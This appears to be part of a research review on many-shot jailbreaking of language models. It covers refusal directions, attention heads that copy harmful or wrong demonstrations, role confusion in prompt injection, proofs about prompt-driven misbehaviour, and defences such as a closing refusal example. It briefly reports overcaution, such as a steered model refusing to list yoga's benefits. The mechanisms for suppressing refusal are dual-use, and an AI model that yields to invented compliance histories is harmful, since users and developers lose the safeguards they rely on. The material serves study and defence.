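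Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in language models, in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with 1 billion weights each on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying (31.7% of tokens), which removed most of the reward for learning to copy.

The altered model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had no such effect in an early comparison. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the model trained with random tokens ignored and 13.3% for the altered model.

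The altered model could still learn from a few demonstrations. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as translation or naming capital cities, it averaged 19.5% with five demonstrations, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from copying an answer that happened to appear in the demonstrations. When the researchers excluded those answers, the altered model did better, averaging 22.1% compared with 15.1%.

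Function vector heads also developed in the altered model and still mattered for these tasks. The altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so this is only a partial version of the test that Yin and Steinhardt proposed. But it does show that function vector heads do not depend on the usual sudden rise of copying. Similarly, Sabry and Belz found that extra training on copying hardly changed models' few-shot results.

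### Could developers turn in-context learning down?

Şahin and colleagues' experiment shows that training can weaken one part of in-context learning and leave another largely intact. But on tasks where the answer was in the prompt, the altered model did worse than the ordinary model in nearly all cases where the two clearly differed. Its loss on ordinary text was also higher after 5,000 steps, at 3.76 compared with 2.67. A model that avoids repeating phrases would be a poor choice for editing a document or continuing a program.

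Developers may also be able to shape how a model learns from its prompt by choosing the training data, without changing the training objective. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how a small shift in the training data would affect each attention head in a language model with 3 million parameters. When they gave more weight to the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit, the circuit formed earlier. Giving those tokens less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming.

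In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge sequences of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well: the brackets nest properly, or there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the second rule. By changing the weight of particular examples, they changed how many models learned each rule. Safety would require this kind of control, because developers want to influence what a model does in cases that the training data leave open. But the method depended on knowing both rules in advance, and no one has a comparable list of the rules a large language model might learn.

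None of these experiments measured harmful compliance, and the models had no safety training. It is therefore unknown whether any change to pretraining would lower the exponent in the power law for harmful demonstrations while preserving it for useful ones. Post-training can change how models respond to demonstrations, as preference optimisation did in OLMo, but that doesn't show that it can change their underlying ability to learn from them.

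Reducing the diversity of the training data looks like a poor way to make a model safer. In the two-letter example, the memorising model treated the unfamiliar chain as the most similar chain from its training, instead of ignoring it, and made confident mistakes. A model that could only recognise familiar sources could still comply with harmful requests, because its pretraining text includes examples of people complying. It might also need fewer demonstrations, since in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, identifying a known chain took a shorter sequence than estimating a chain's probabilities from scratch.

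Weakening copying would probably not be enough either, because the model in Şahin and colleagues' training could still produce new answers largely as well as before. Their method separates copying from working out a rule, but a developer needs to separate harmful demonstrations from harmless ones, and a model can learn from both kinds by copying or by working out a rule.

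## What happens inside when demonstrations override refusal?

A safety-trained model treats harmful and harmless requests differently when its prompt has no demonstrations. If researchers can find that difference in the activations, they can add demonstrations and see what happens to it. Most of this work builds on the earlier discoveries of a direction in the activations that controls refusal and a group of attention heads that copy wrong answers from demonstrations.

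### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after each instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

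This produces a candidate for every layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate examples.

To test it, they removed the part of every activation that points along the direction. If the direction were the first of two axes, the activation (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the removal, and they refused far fewer after it. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In most models, removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

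But the direction is only part of the mechanism. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its default one. Text in the prompt could therefore preserve many refusals without the direction. Arditi and colleagues also warn that they don't know what the direction represents, and that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

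Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, meaning that any positive mixture of up to five directions also controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had much the same effect.

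Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, summarises experiments in which a model represented harmfulness at the instruction and refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Arditi and colleagues made a first attempt to explain how a prompt suppresses refusal. They added a jailbreak string, meaningless to humans, to 128 harmful requests for a small Qwen model. The string reduced the activation along the refusal direction at the last token to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length had little effect. The eight attention heads that contributed most to this direction also shifted their attention from the request to the string. They tested only one string on one model, and the string contained no demonstrations.

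### Heads that copy wrong answers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied demonstrations that were wrong rather than harmful. They gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations from text classification datasets, with the labels either all correct or systematically swapped. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see what answer the model would have given if it had stopped there.

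In the early layers, correct and swapped labels led to similar accuracy. Then the two sharply diverged, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on nearly every dataset. After that point, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. Disabling parts of GPT-J after layer 16 showed which components were responsible:

| Part of GPT-J disabled | Accuracy with swapped labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
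|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Late attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late feedforward layers only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

In GPT-J, nearly all the damage came from the late attention heads. In GPT-NeoX, however, disabling the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with swapped labels.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. When the model has to classify "beet", such a head attends to the labels that followed other vegetables in the prompt. If those labels were all "sport", the head makes "sport" more likely. The researchers used a toy dataset to identify five of these heads. Disabling them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels across 14 real datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct.

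Most of the gap remained, so other components must contribute. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later identified two more groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues did their work before Yin and Steinhardt separated induction heads from function vector heads, and some of the five heads may be both.

The experiments show that demonstrations can change a model's answer without erasing the better one, which was still available in the middle layers. Something similar might happen to refusal, although copying a label is much simpler than writing a harmful answer.

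### How a harmful request drifts towards the harmless ones

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen and colleagues studied activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B during a many-shot attack. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful request and recorded the activation of the prompt's last token. To map these activations in two dimensions, they found the two directions along which activations varied most across a set of harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations.

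With one demonstration, the request's activation lay among those of the harmful prompts. It moved towards the harmless ones each time the number of demonstrations increased, and with 16 it was entirely on the harmless side. The researchers call this activation drift and suggest that each demonstration adds a small push in the same direction.

The drift plausibly corresponds to the steady rise in harmful answers, but crossing to the harmless side doesn't guarantee compliance. In another of their experiments, Qwen gave harmful responses to only 22.0% of HarmBench requests after 32 demonstrations, twice the number needed for the activation to cross. The request on the map may have been an easy one. They also didn't compare the drift with that from harmless demonstrations or filler text of the same length. Kim and colleagues found that both can weaken refusals, so some of the drift may come from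 length or format.

### Is the drift a form of fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning, in which the demonstrations act on the model like training on the same harmful examples. Their argument starts from the exact but very general result that a prompt's effect on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in its weights. They then approximate the change in the request's activation as:

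change in activation ≈ −(η ÷ N) × sum over demonstrations of (sensitivity of the activation to the weights × gradient of the loss on that demonstration)

N is the number of demonstrations and η is the step size. The formula comes from a first-order approximation, which treats the model as linear over a small step.

The derivation assumes that demonstrations are equivalent to a step of fine-tuning, which is what it was meant to prove. It defines the activation after the demonstrations as the activation after a fine-tuning step, then works out what a small step would do. It also uses a first-order approximation, which is least reliable for large changes, and moving from the harmful region to the harmless one is presumably a large change.

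The formula doesn't predict a steady drift either, because it divides by N, the number of demonstrations. Suppose η is 1 and each demonstration pushes the activation by 0.1. One demonstration moves it by 0.1, and sixteen move it by 1.6 ÷ 16, which is also 0.1. The drift would grow only if η grew with N, but a larger η makes the approximation less accurate.

A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the 16 demonstrations and check whether the request's activation moves in the same direction. Chen and colleagues do not report running this test.

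### Why does one refusal at the end work?

Their interpretation led Chen and colleagues to a defence, which they call SafeEnd. If harmful demonstrations act like harmful training, they reasoned, an example of refusal should push the other way. SafeEnd adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's request. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals. These are the shares of HarmBench requests on which a many-shot attack succeeded:

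| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper gives these as results for 32 demonstrations. Elsewhere, however, it gives 63.5% as Llama's rate with 64 demonstrations and 39.5% as Qwen's with 256, so some of the figures without the defence may come from longer prompts. With the defence, the attack success rate stayed at about 4% or lower for prompts with up to 256 demonstrations in all four models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

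The measured side effects were small. Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability and long-context reading fell from 33.9 to 33.6. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Qwen's refusal rate on a second set of harmless questions doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to Llama's response time.

SafeEnd cannot work in quite the way that Chen and colleagues describe. They write the change at the user's request as a sum:

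total change at the request ≈ change from the harmful demonstrations + change from the refusal example

But a token cannot attend to later tokens, so an example placed after the request cannot change the request's activations. It can change only the activations that come later, including those at the last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its response.

The effect of position is also evidence against a simple sum, which would be the same in any order. The attack still succeeded on 58.0% of requests when the researchers put the refusal example at the start of Llama's prompt, compared with 42.5% when they put it in the middle and 4.2% at the end. A version of implicit fine-tuning that gives later examples more weight could explain this.

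A simpler explanation is that the model continues the most recent pattern, which is now a refusal. Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations had the most effect near the end of the prompt, which fits this explanation. SafeEnd's results against two attacks that escalate over several turns of conversation, instead of listing demonstrations, also fit. It reduced the attacks' success rates from as high as 100% to 0.0% in all four models in the table.

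Researchers could test which explanation is right by replacing the refusal example with a harmless exchange. If that also stopped the attack, the interruption would matter more than the refusal. They could also measure whether the refusal example restores the refusal direction at the last token. The defence may be useful whatever the mechanism, though Chen and colleagues leave testing against more adaptive attackers to future work.

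### Do refusal and continuation compete?

A model's pretrained habit of continuing text can conflict with its training to refuse. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that favor continuing and heads that favor refusing in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used an attack that exploits the habit of continuing text, and did not test many-shot prompts.

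They first used patching to find the heads that mattered most to the attack, then disabled each one. If the attack succeeded more often without a head, they called it a safety head. If it succeeded less often, they called it a continuation head. Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. On one benchmark, the attack normally succeeded against Llama 2 on 16.0% of requests. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold lowered this to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads instead raised it to 64.2%.

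The safety heads seem to do different jobs in the two models. To separate recognising harm from the habit of refusing, Deng and colleagues asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful, but reversed the usual answers so that a word of acceptance meant "harmful". Disabling the safety heads in Llama 2 reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so they appear to help it recognise harm. In Qwen, disabling them made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model gave a word of refusal even when that was the wrong answer. A defence that strengthens safety heads might therefore improve recognition in one model but only increase refusals in another.

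The researchers then used both groups of heads to steer the models. For each new token, the model runs three times: normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. The method then adjusts the score of every possible next token:

new score = normal score + α × (score with safety heads amplified − score with continuation heads amplified)

For example, suppose α is 1 and a word that begins a refusal scores 2 in the normal run, 4 with the safety heads amplified and 1 with the continuation heads amplified. Its new score is 2 + (4 − 1) = 5. A word that begins a compliant answer scores 3, 2 and 5 in the same three runs, so its new score is 3 + (2 − 5) = 0. The refusal word now has the higher score, so the model refuses instead of complying.

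Because three runs per token take a lot of compute, Deng and colleagues also trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered version. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on a benchmark of 100 harmful requests and how well the models followed ordinary instructions.

| Method | Llama 2: attack success | Llama 2: instruction following | Qwen2.5: attack success | Qwen2.5: instruction following |
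|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31.6% | 36% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 8% | 26.3% | 18% | 59.2% |
| Steering with random heads | 24% | 28.8% | 30% | 65.1% |
| Steering with the identified heads | 11% | 29.8% | 9% | 61.6% |
| Copy trained to imitate the steering | 9% | 31.4% | 8% | 71.9% |

Steering with random heads had little effect on the attack, which supports the claim that the identified heads matter. Steering made Qwen noticeably worse at following instructions whichever heads it used, but the copy avoided most of that decline. The copy's success doesn't confirm the competition account, because the copy may have learned to refuse through a different mechanism. Deng and colleagues cut off every response after 32 tokens, so they would have missed any response that began with a warning and complied later.

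If many-shot jailbreaking works through the same competition, adding harmful demonstrations should strengthen the continuation heads, weaken the safety heads, or both. This would be straightforward to measure in either model.

### Signs of harm that remain after refusal fails

Yin, Han and Li (2026) tested many-shot prompts and several other attacks on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They needed pairs of prompts in which the model refused a request when asked directly but answered the same request under attack. They obtained 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2 from about 10,000 attempts.

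They measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction and found two groups that behaved differently under attack. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the first few layers, responded to harmful requests but became less active when the attack succeeded. Another 17 heads in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, mostly in the middle layers, became more active.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the suppressed heads matter by lowering their contribution to refusal while the model read plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised compliance from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Doing the same to about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few heads is enough to stop these models from refusing most plain harmful requests, though the researchers note that real attacks may also work in other ways. A tougher comparison would have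 used heads that respond to harm but are unaffected by attacks, since random heads may have little to do with refusal.

The researchers interpret the activity that remains in the middle layers as a lasting representation of harm, but given their analysis of individual tokens, much of it may be a response to the attack's wording rather than to the harm in the request. The words of the original request had similar, small effects on both groups of heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations. The words added by the attack lowered activity in the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised it in the others by about as much. In a many-shot prompt, responses to wording and to harm are even harder to separate because the added text is itself full of harmful content.

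Either way, the signal is useful for detection. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads a broader set of harm-related activations and needs no training. On one benchmark, sorting harmful from harmless prompts by whether Gemma 2B refused them gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when there are no errors) of 0.270. The detector scored 0.976 using the same model's activations, which shows that the information needed to refuse was present in the model but not reflected in its output.

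This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' map, where the harmful request ended up among harmless ones. But they measured only the last token and plotted only two directions, so harm could still have been represented elsewhere. *HARC* (2026) also found that jailbreaks differ in which signals they suppress. One suppressed only the refusal signal, another only the harmfulness signal, and a third both. In the first two cases, both signals returned strongly once the model had begun to answer, but by then it was too late to change the response. None of the three was a many-shot attack, so nobody yet knows which pattern harmful demonstrations produce.

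### Why invented dialogue counts as the model's own conduct

The answers in a many-shot jailbreak's demonstrations did not come from the model, but it has no separate memory to check them against. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, with role tags marking the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its responses and tool output. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, anyone who rewrites an earlier response in that sequence also rewrites the model's only record of its past behaviour.

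Ye and colleagues found that style often matters more than the tags meant to show the model who is speaking. They wrapped the same pieces of web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe to identify the tag from the activations. Because the text was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. That average was 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they tagged the entire conversation as the user's words.

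The result was similar in four models with 20 to 120 billion weights. When the researchers labelled users' messages as the output of a tool, the probes still gave those messages a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's words. Plainly stating who was speaking also shifted the probes' results.

This confusion predicted whether attacks would succeed. In one test, the researchers added text that imitated a model's private reasoning to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they reworded the text to remove the style and keep the argument. This suggests that the style helped cause the attack's success, though the rewording may have changed more than who seemed to be speaking. Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% where the probe found the least resemblance to real reasoning and 90% where it found the most. Ye and colleagues add that the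 leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, apparently by disregarding reasoning that doesn't match their own style.

They describe many-shot jailbreaking as a way of faking a history of compliance, but they did not test it. Their findings apply most clearly when somebody pastes an invented dialogue into a single user message. The tag correctly marks all of it as the user's, but the model may still process the parts written like an assistant's responses as its own. A model that relied on the tags would be better protected.

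If an API lets a user supply earlier assistant turns, the responses the user invents carry the real assistant tag. A model that read every tag correctly would still treat those responses as its own, so better role perception would not help.

Some behaviour does depend on labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Grok 4.1 followed its own history of bad advice more often than the same words from a tool, a difference that style cannot explain. Researchers could connect the two findings by applying role probes to many-shot prompts. If role confusion contributes to the jailbreak, then when demonstrations have the same content, models should comply more often if the probes identify the invented answers as the assistant's.

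## Can any behaviour be ruled out for every prompt?

Nobody can test every prompt, so only a proof could rule a behaviour out completely. Most of the relevant proofs published since 2023 show instead that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will always bring the behaviour out. How much these results matter depends on whether real models satisfy the assumptions.

### A model as a mixture of good and bad

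Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduced a framework called behaviour expectation bounds. It scores every sentence for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour expectation after a given prompt is the average score of its next sentence. An attacker looks for a prompt that pushes this average towards −1.

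The framework treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P(text) = w × P₋(text) + (1 − w) × P₊(text)

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and w is the weight of the bad part before the model sees a prompt. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight w is greater than zero, and the same w works for texts of any length.
- The bad part stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its average score is no higher than some negative number γ.
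- Evidence can tell the parts apart. In text written by P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average, which multiplies the odds by e^β.

The proof uses the same Bayesian updating as the theory that models infer a concept from their prompt:

odds of the bad part after the prompt = w ÷ (1 − w) × P₋(prompt) ÷ P₊(prompt)

Consider all the texts of n sentences that P₋ might write. On average, the logarithm of the last ratio is more than β × n, so at least one of these texts must reach that value. Using it as the prompt multiplies the odds by at least e^(βn). However small w is, a large enough n makes the bad part almost certain, and the model then continues nearly as P₋ would. To bring the behaviour expectation below γ + ε, it is enough to have:

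n = [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] ÷ β sentences

Because the formula contains only the logarithm of w, making the bad part rarer gives little protection. With invented values of β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

| Weight of the bad part | Sentences that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6 |
| 1 in a million | 9 |
| 1 in a trillion | 16 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | 30 |

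Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to some common defences. If the developer puts a safety instruction at the start, the attacker's text has to grow roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more. If the system generates k responses and returns the best one, the attacker needs another log(k) ÷ β sentences, which is about 3.5 for the best of 1,000 when β is 2. This last result assumes the system must return a response even if all of them are bad, so it does not cover a system that can decline to answer.

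The researchers also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to write disagreeable statements and used samples of the copy's text as prompts. The chat model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. Across the behaviours they measured, log(1/w) was between 18 and 30, so w was between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion.

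The estimated β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the pretrained model. Post-training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though Wolf and colleagues only conjecture this.

Making a model disagreeable is much easier than making it answer a dangerous request. With dangerous requests, each added demonstration seems to supply less evidence than the last. The theorem still holds if the evidence from each sentence shrinks slowly enough. If the total evidence grows only as the square root of the number of sentences, the prompt needs about 77 sentences instead of the nine in the table.

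### How much does the theorem assume?

Anyone can split a model's output into better and worse parts, but the mixture also requires w to stay the same for texts of any length, which is a strong assumption. The equation then implies that P(text) is never less than w × P₋(text). The model's total loss on a text sampled from P₋ can therefore exceed P₋'s own by at most log(1/w), however long the text is.

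If w is one in a million, that allowance is 13.8 nats. A model that predicted bad text 0.1 nats per sentence worse than P₋ would use it up in 138 sentences. After that, it would have to predict bad text about as well as P₋ does, which is nearly what the theorem is meant to prove.

The theorem therefore requires more than a behaviour having some probability above zero. Imagine a model whose next sentence has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, whatever came before. This model can always misbehave, but no prompt makes misbehaviour more likely. The theorem does not apply to it, because ten bad sentences in a row have a probability of 10^(−60), and the probability keeps shrinking with each further bad sentence until it is too small for any fixed w.

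A pretrained model that perfectly matched its training text would satisfy the mixture equation, since that text comes from many sources and some are bad. But post-training rewards good responses rather than training the model to match a body of text, so it may not preserve a fixed weight for the bad part. Researchers could test this by giving a model very long stretches of bad text and comparing its prediction error with that of a model trained to write such text. If the bad part does keep a fixed weight, the first model's total extra error should level off as the text gets longer.

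The power law for demonstrations suggests that a model might not meet the theorem's assumptions. If the exponent is below 1, the loss above the floor, summed over demonstrations, grows without limit, whereas a fixed w would keep that sum bounded. Such a model could still be unsafe, because under the power law harmful answers become more likely with every demonstration.

A finite context window limits prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge could act as a guardrail. The protection is weak if evidence builds up quickly. With β = 2, a window of 1,000 sentences could supply 2,000 nats of evidence, so w would have to be below e^(−2000) to keep the bad part less likely than the good one. If the evidence grew with the square root of length, w would have to be below about 1 in 3 × 10^27. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and a dangerous answer usually needs many sentences.

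### Can a prompt add a behaviour the model never learned?

In the mixture theorem, the bad behaviour is already in the model. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, asked whether a prompt can make a fixed model do anything at all. They proved that a single set of transformer weights can approximate any continuous function of a certain kind to within any error tolerance, given the right prompt. A smaller error requires a longer prompt, but not a larger model.

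Petrov (2025) sets out the construction in full in a thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*. The inputs are points on a sphere, and the prompt works as a lookup table. Each entry stores a location and the value that the function should have there. A single attention head compares the input with the stored locations and returns a weighted average of the values:

weight of an entry = e^(λ × similarity to the input) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all entries

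Suppose the points lie on a circle, and the table stores the value 2 at 0°, 5 at 90° and 1 at 180°. For an input at 10°, similarity is the cosine of the angle between the input and each entry. With λ = 5, the first entry gets 98.3% of the weight and the second gets 1.7%, so the head returns about 2.05. Adding entries and increasing λ makes the approximation as accurate as required.

The head needs only three times as many dimensions as the input, so that it can keep the input, the stored locations and the stored values separate. For functions that turn one sequence into another, Petrov's construction needs two more attention layers than there are items in the sequence. An earlier construction had to build every possible function into the weights, which made the model enormous.

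The prompts are enormous instead. In the smallest case the theorem covers, an eight-dimensional sphere, the bound on prompt length grows as the error to the power of −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10^113. The bound may not be tight, so much shorter prompts may be enough. However, the prompt entries are continuous vectors, and encoding them as text would make the prompt longer.

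The other main objection is that Petrov chose the weights by hand and considers them unlikely to arise from training on real data. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) partly answers this by proving that a single attention layer with random weights can also approximate a broad class of functions. For each function, Hsu and Lai solve a set of linear equations to find prompt vectors that make the layer behave like a lookup table. The number of vectors needed also grows much more slowly than in Petrov's construction as the error shrinks. For a Lipschitz function (one with limited steepness) in eight dimensions, halving the error, as the theorem measures it, takes about 32 times as many vectors.

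The method still requires access to the weights and the ability to insert any vector into the prompt. Someone typing text can use only the vectors for the model's vocabulary. A single random layer is also very different from a trained model with dozens of layers.

Both constructions put the desired behaviour into the prompt. To make a model explain a dangerous procedure this way, an attacker would have to write the procedure into the lookup table, and so wouldn't need the model. This is clearest for the random network, which contains no knowledge of its own. Universal approximation is more relevant to agents, because an attacker may already know which harmful action they want but need the agent's access to carry it out.

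In other proofs, the prompt stores something more compact than a table. Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, showed that a prompt can program a transformer to imitate another neural network. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that there is a finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. Changing the architecture may not help, because Petrov also proved universality for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and newer state space models.

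These are mostly proofs that a suitable model exists, but a safety guarantee concerns a particular trained model. Petrov leaves open whether models trained on internet text are universal in this sense, and some evidence in the thesis suggests limits. A prefix cannot change how an attention head divides its attention among the tokens after it. In experiments, learned prefixes failed on entirely new tasks that a little fine-tuning could teach. The lookup table avoids the limit on attention because the input attends to the prompt, but a trained model might not have a head that attends to prompts in that way.

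### Does usefulness bring the vulnerability with it?

Millière argues, though not from a theorem, that jailbreaks use the same adaptability that makes models useful, so developers cannot easily block them without losing some of that usefulness. Longer context windows make jailbreaks harder to prevent because they give attackers more room in the prompt.

The argument draws on the idea that in-context learning is a kind of virtual fine-tuning. Millière cites a study in which real fine-tuning on only 100 harmful question-answer pairs led to a violation rate above 99% on new questions. If demonstrations work like fine-tuning, they should undo safety training too. The evidence that language models run gradient descent on their prompts is weak, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because demonstrations weaken refusals whatever the mechanism.

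The goals of post-training can also conflict. Developers want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker can present a harmful request so that refusing it seems unkind or unhelpful. A rule that harmlessness always comes first resolves such conflicts only if the model detects that harmlessness is at stake, and training it to be more cautious can make it refuse harmless requests.

The useful ability and the vulnerability may still be separable, because two behaviours can depend on the same components and diverge later in the network. A model could learn a translation task from its prompt and still refuse every request it recognised as harmful, however many demonstrations of compliance the prompt contained. Llama already does something similar when it copies the format of its demonstrations but refuses the request.

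Recognising harm is the harder problem, because whether a request is harmful often depends on the rest of the prompt, which may explain who is asking or define the terms the request uses. A model that ignored this context would miss some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, but using the context gives an attacker a way to influence the model's judgement. This is the best argument for a lasting trade-off, though it leaves open how large the trade-off has to be.

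Millière calls it "inherently challenging" to constrain in-context learning without making the model less useful, which is a more cautious claim than "inseparable" suggests. He also allows that the link might disappear in larger models, though he saw no compelling evidence that it would.

### Removing a behaviour, or checking for it outside the model

If training removed the bad part completely, w would be zero and the mixture theorem would no longer apply. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that common post-training methods only make harmful outputs less likely. They also put filters around a range of models and found that harmful outputs became rarer with more filtering but levelled off above zero.

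This is weak evidence of a permanent floor. The researchers identified harm by keywords, so harmless answers containing those words could alone create a floor. Language models also normally give every token some probability, so harmful text is almost never strictly impossible. A more realistic goal is a low ceiling on the probability of harm that holds for every prompt, like the imaginary model's constant one-in-a-million risk. Nobody has proved such a ceiling for a large language model that remains generally useful.

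The mixture theorem also does not cover separate checks that can block a prompt or a response. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves limits for some of these checks. In one result, the attacker and the model share a secret key, which the attacker uses to disguise harmful prompts as innocent ones. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no filter that runs in a reasonable time can tell the disguised prompts from innocent ones. The researchers concede that this result depends on the model cooperating with the attacker. It also concerns filters that read only the prompt, whereas a check on the response would have access to what the model wrote.

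In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues for a more general limit by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But no theorem can rule out a guardrail that makes mistakes only by being too strict. A system that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, and one that can only choose from a list of approved replies never gives any other, whatever the prompt. Such systems lose most of a language model's usefulness, and none of these proofs shows how much of it a safe system would have to lose.

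## Do defences need an account of the mechanism?

Developers have built defences without waiting for a theory of in-context learning. The results are a test of the strong claim that no defence against harmful demonstrations will hold until researchers know how models learn from them. Anwar and colleagues argue more cautiously that behavioural tests alone may not be enough to assure safety. They count such tests as evidence of safety, alongside good development practices and scientific understanding.

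### What training did to the power law

Anil and colleagues used the power law for demonstrations to judge defences. Ordinary supervised and reinforcement training raised the intercept (the starting difficulty) but did not lower the exponent (the effect of added demonstrations).

Anil and colleagues then trained models against the attack itself. The supervised version used prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations, which combined harmless and harmful questions and answers in every possible way and always ended with a harmless response. The tests used up to 30 demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced its usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 demonstrations, so that a preference model would penalise harmful answers. Both kinds of training raised the intercept but left the exponent and the floor, K, roughly unchanged. In a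 summary for general readers, they wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

After the supervised training, harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless answers more likely, apparently because the model already gave such answers without them, but harmful demonstrations kept their effect. This suggests that the training changed the model's default behaviour without changing how it learns from a harmful prompt. Anil and colleagues leave open whether a different kind of training would do better, but say it would have to lower the exponent or raise K.

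Changing the prompt took fewer resources and, in one case, was far more effective. Without these changes, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on 256 harmful questions with 205 demonstrations each. Putting 20 examples of refusal in front of the prompt reduced the success rate to 54%. Warning the model before and after the prompt that the question might be a trick reduced it to 2%.

The warning's advantage may come partly from its position, since half of it followed the final request while all the refusals came first. This is consistent with the later finding that a single refusal works far better at the end of a prompt than at the start. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning made the model less useful, but it was the most effective defence in their paper, and writing its few sentences of plain English required no theory of attention heads.

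### A later attempt that flattened the slope

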